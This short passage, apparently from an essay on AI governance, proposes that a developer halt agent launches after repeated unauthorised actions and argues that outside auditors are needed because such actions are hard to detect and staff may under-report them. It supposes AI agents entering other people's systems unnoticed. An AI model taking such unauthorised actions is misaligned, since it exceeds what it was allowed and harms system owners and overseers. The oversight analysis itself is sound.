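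An AI developer could adopt a similar rule, such as halting all launches after three unauthorised actions by its agents in a month until staff have found the causes. But unauthorised actions are harder to detect than downtime. Software measures downtime automatically, and customers complain about it within minutes, whereas an agent can enter somebody else's system without anyone noticing. Staff would also have a reason not to search thoroughly, because every incident they found would bring a halt closer. Outsiders would therefore have to check the count. An auditor would learn more about the company from how often its leaders had overruled the limit than from the limit itself.
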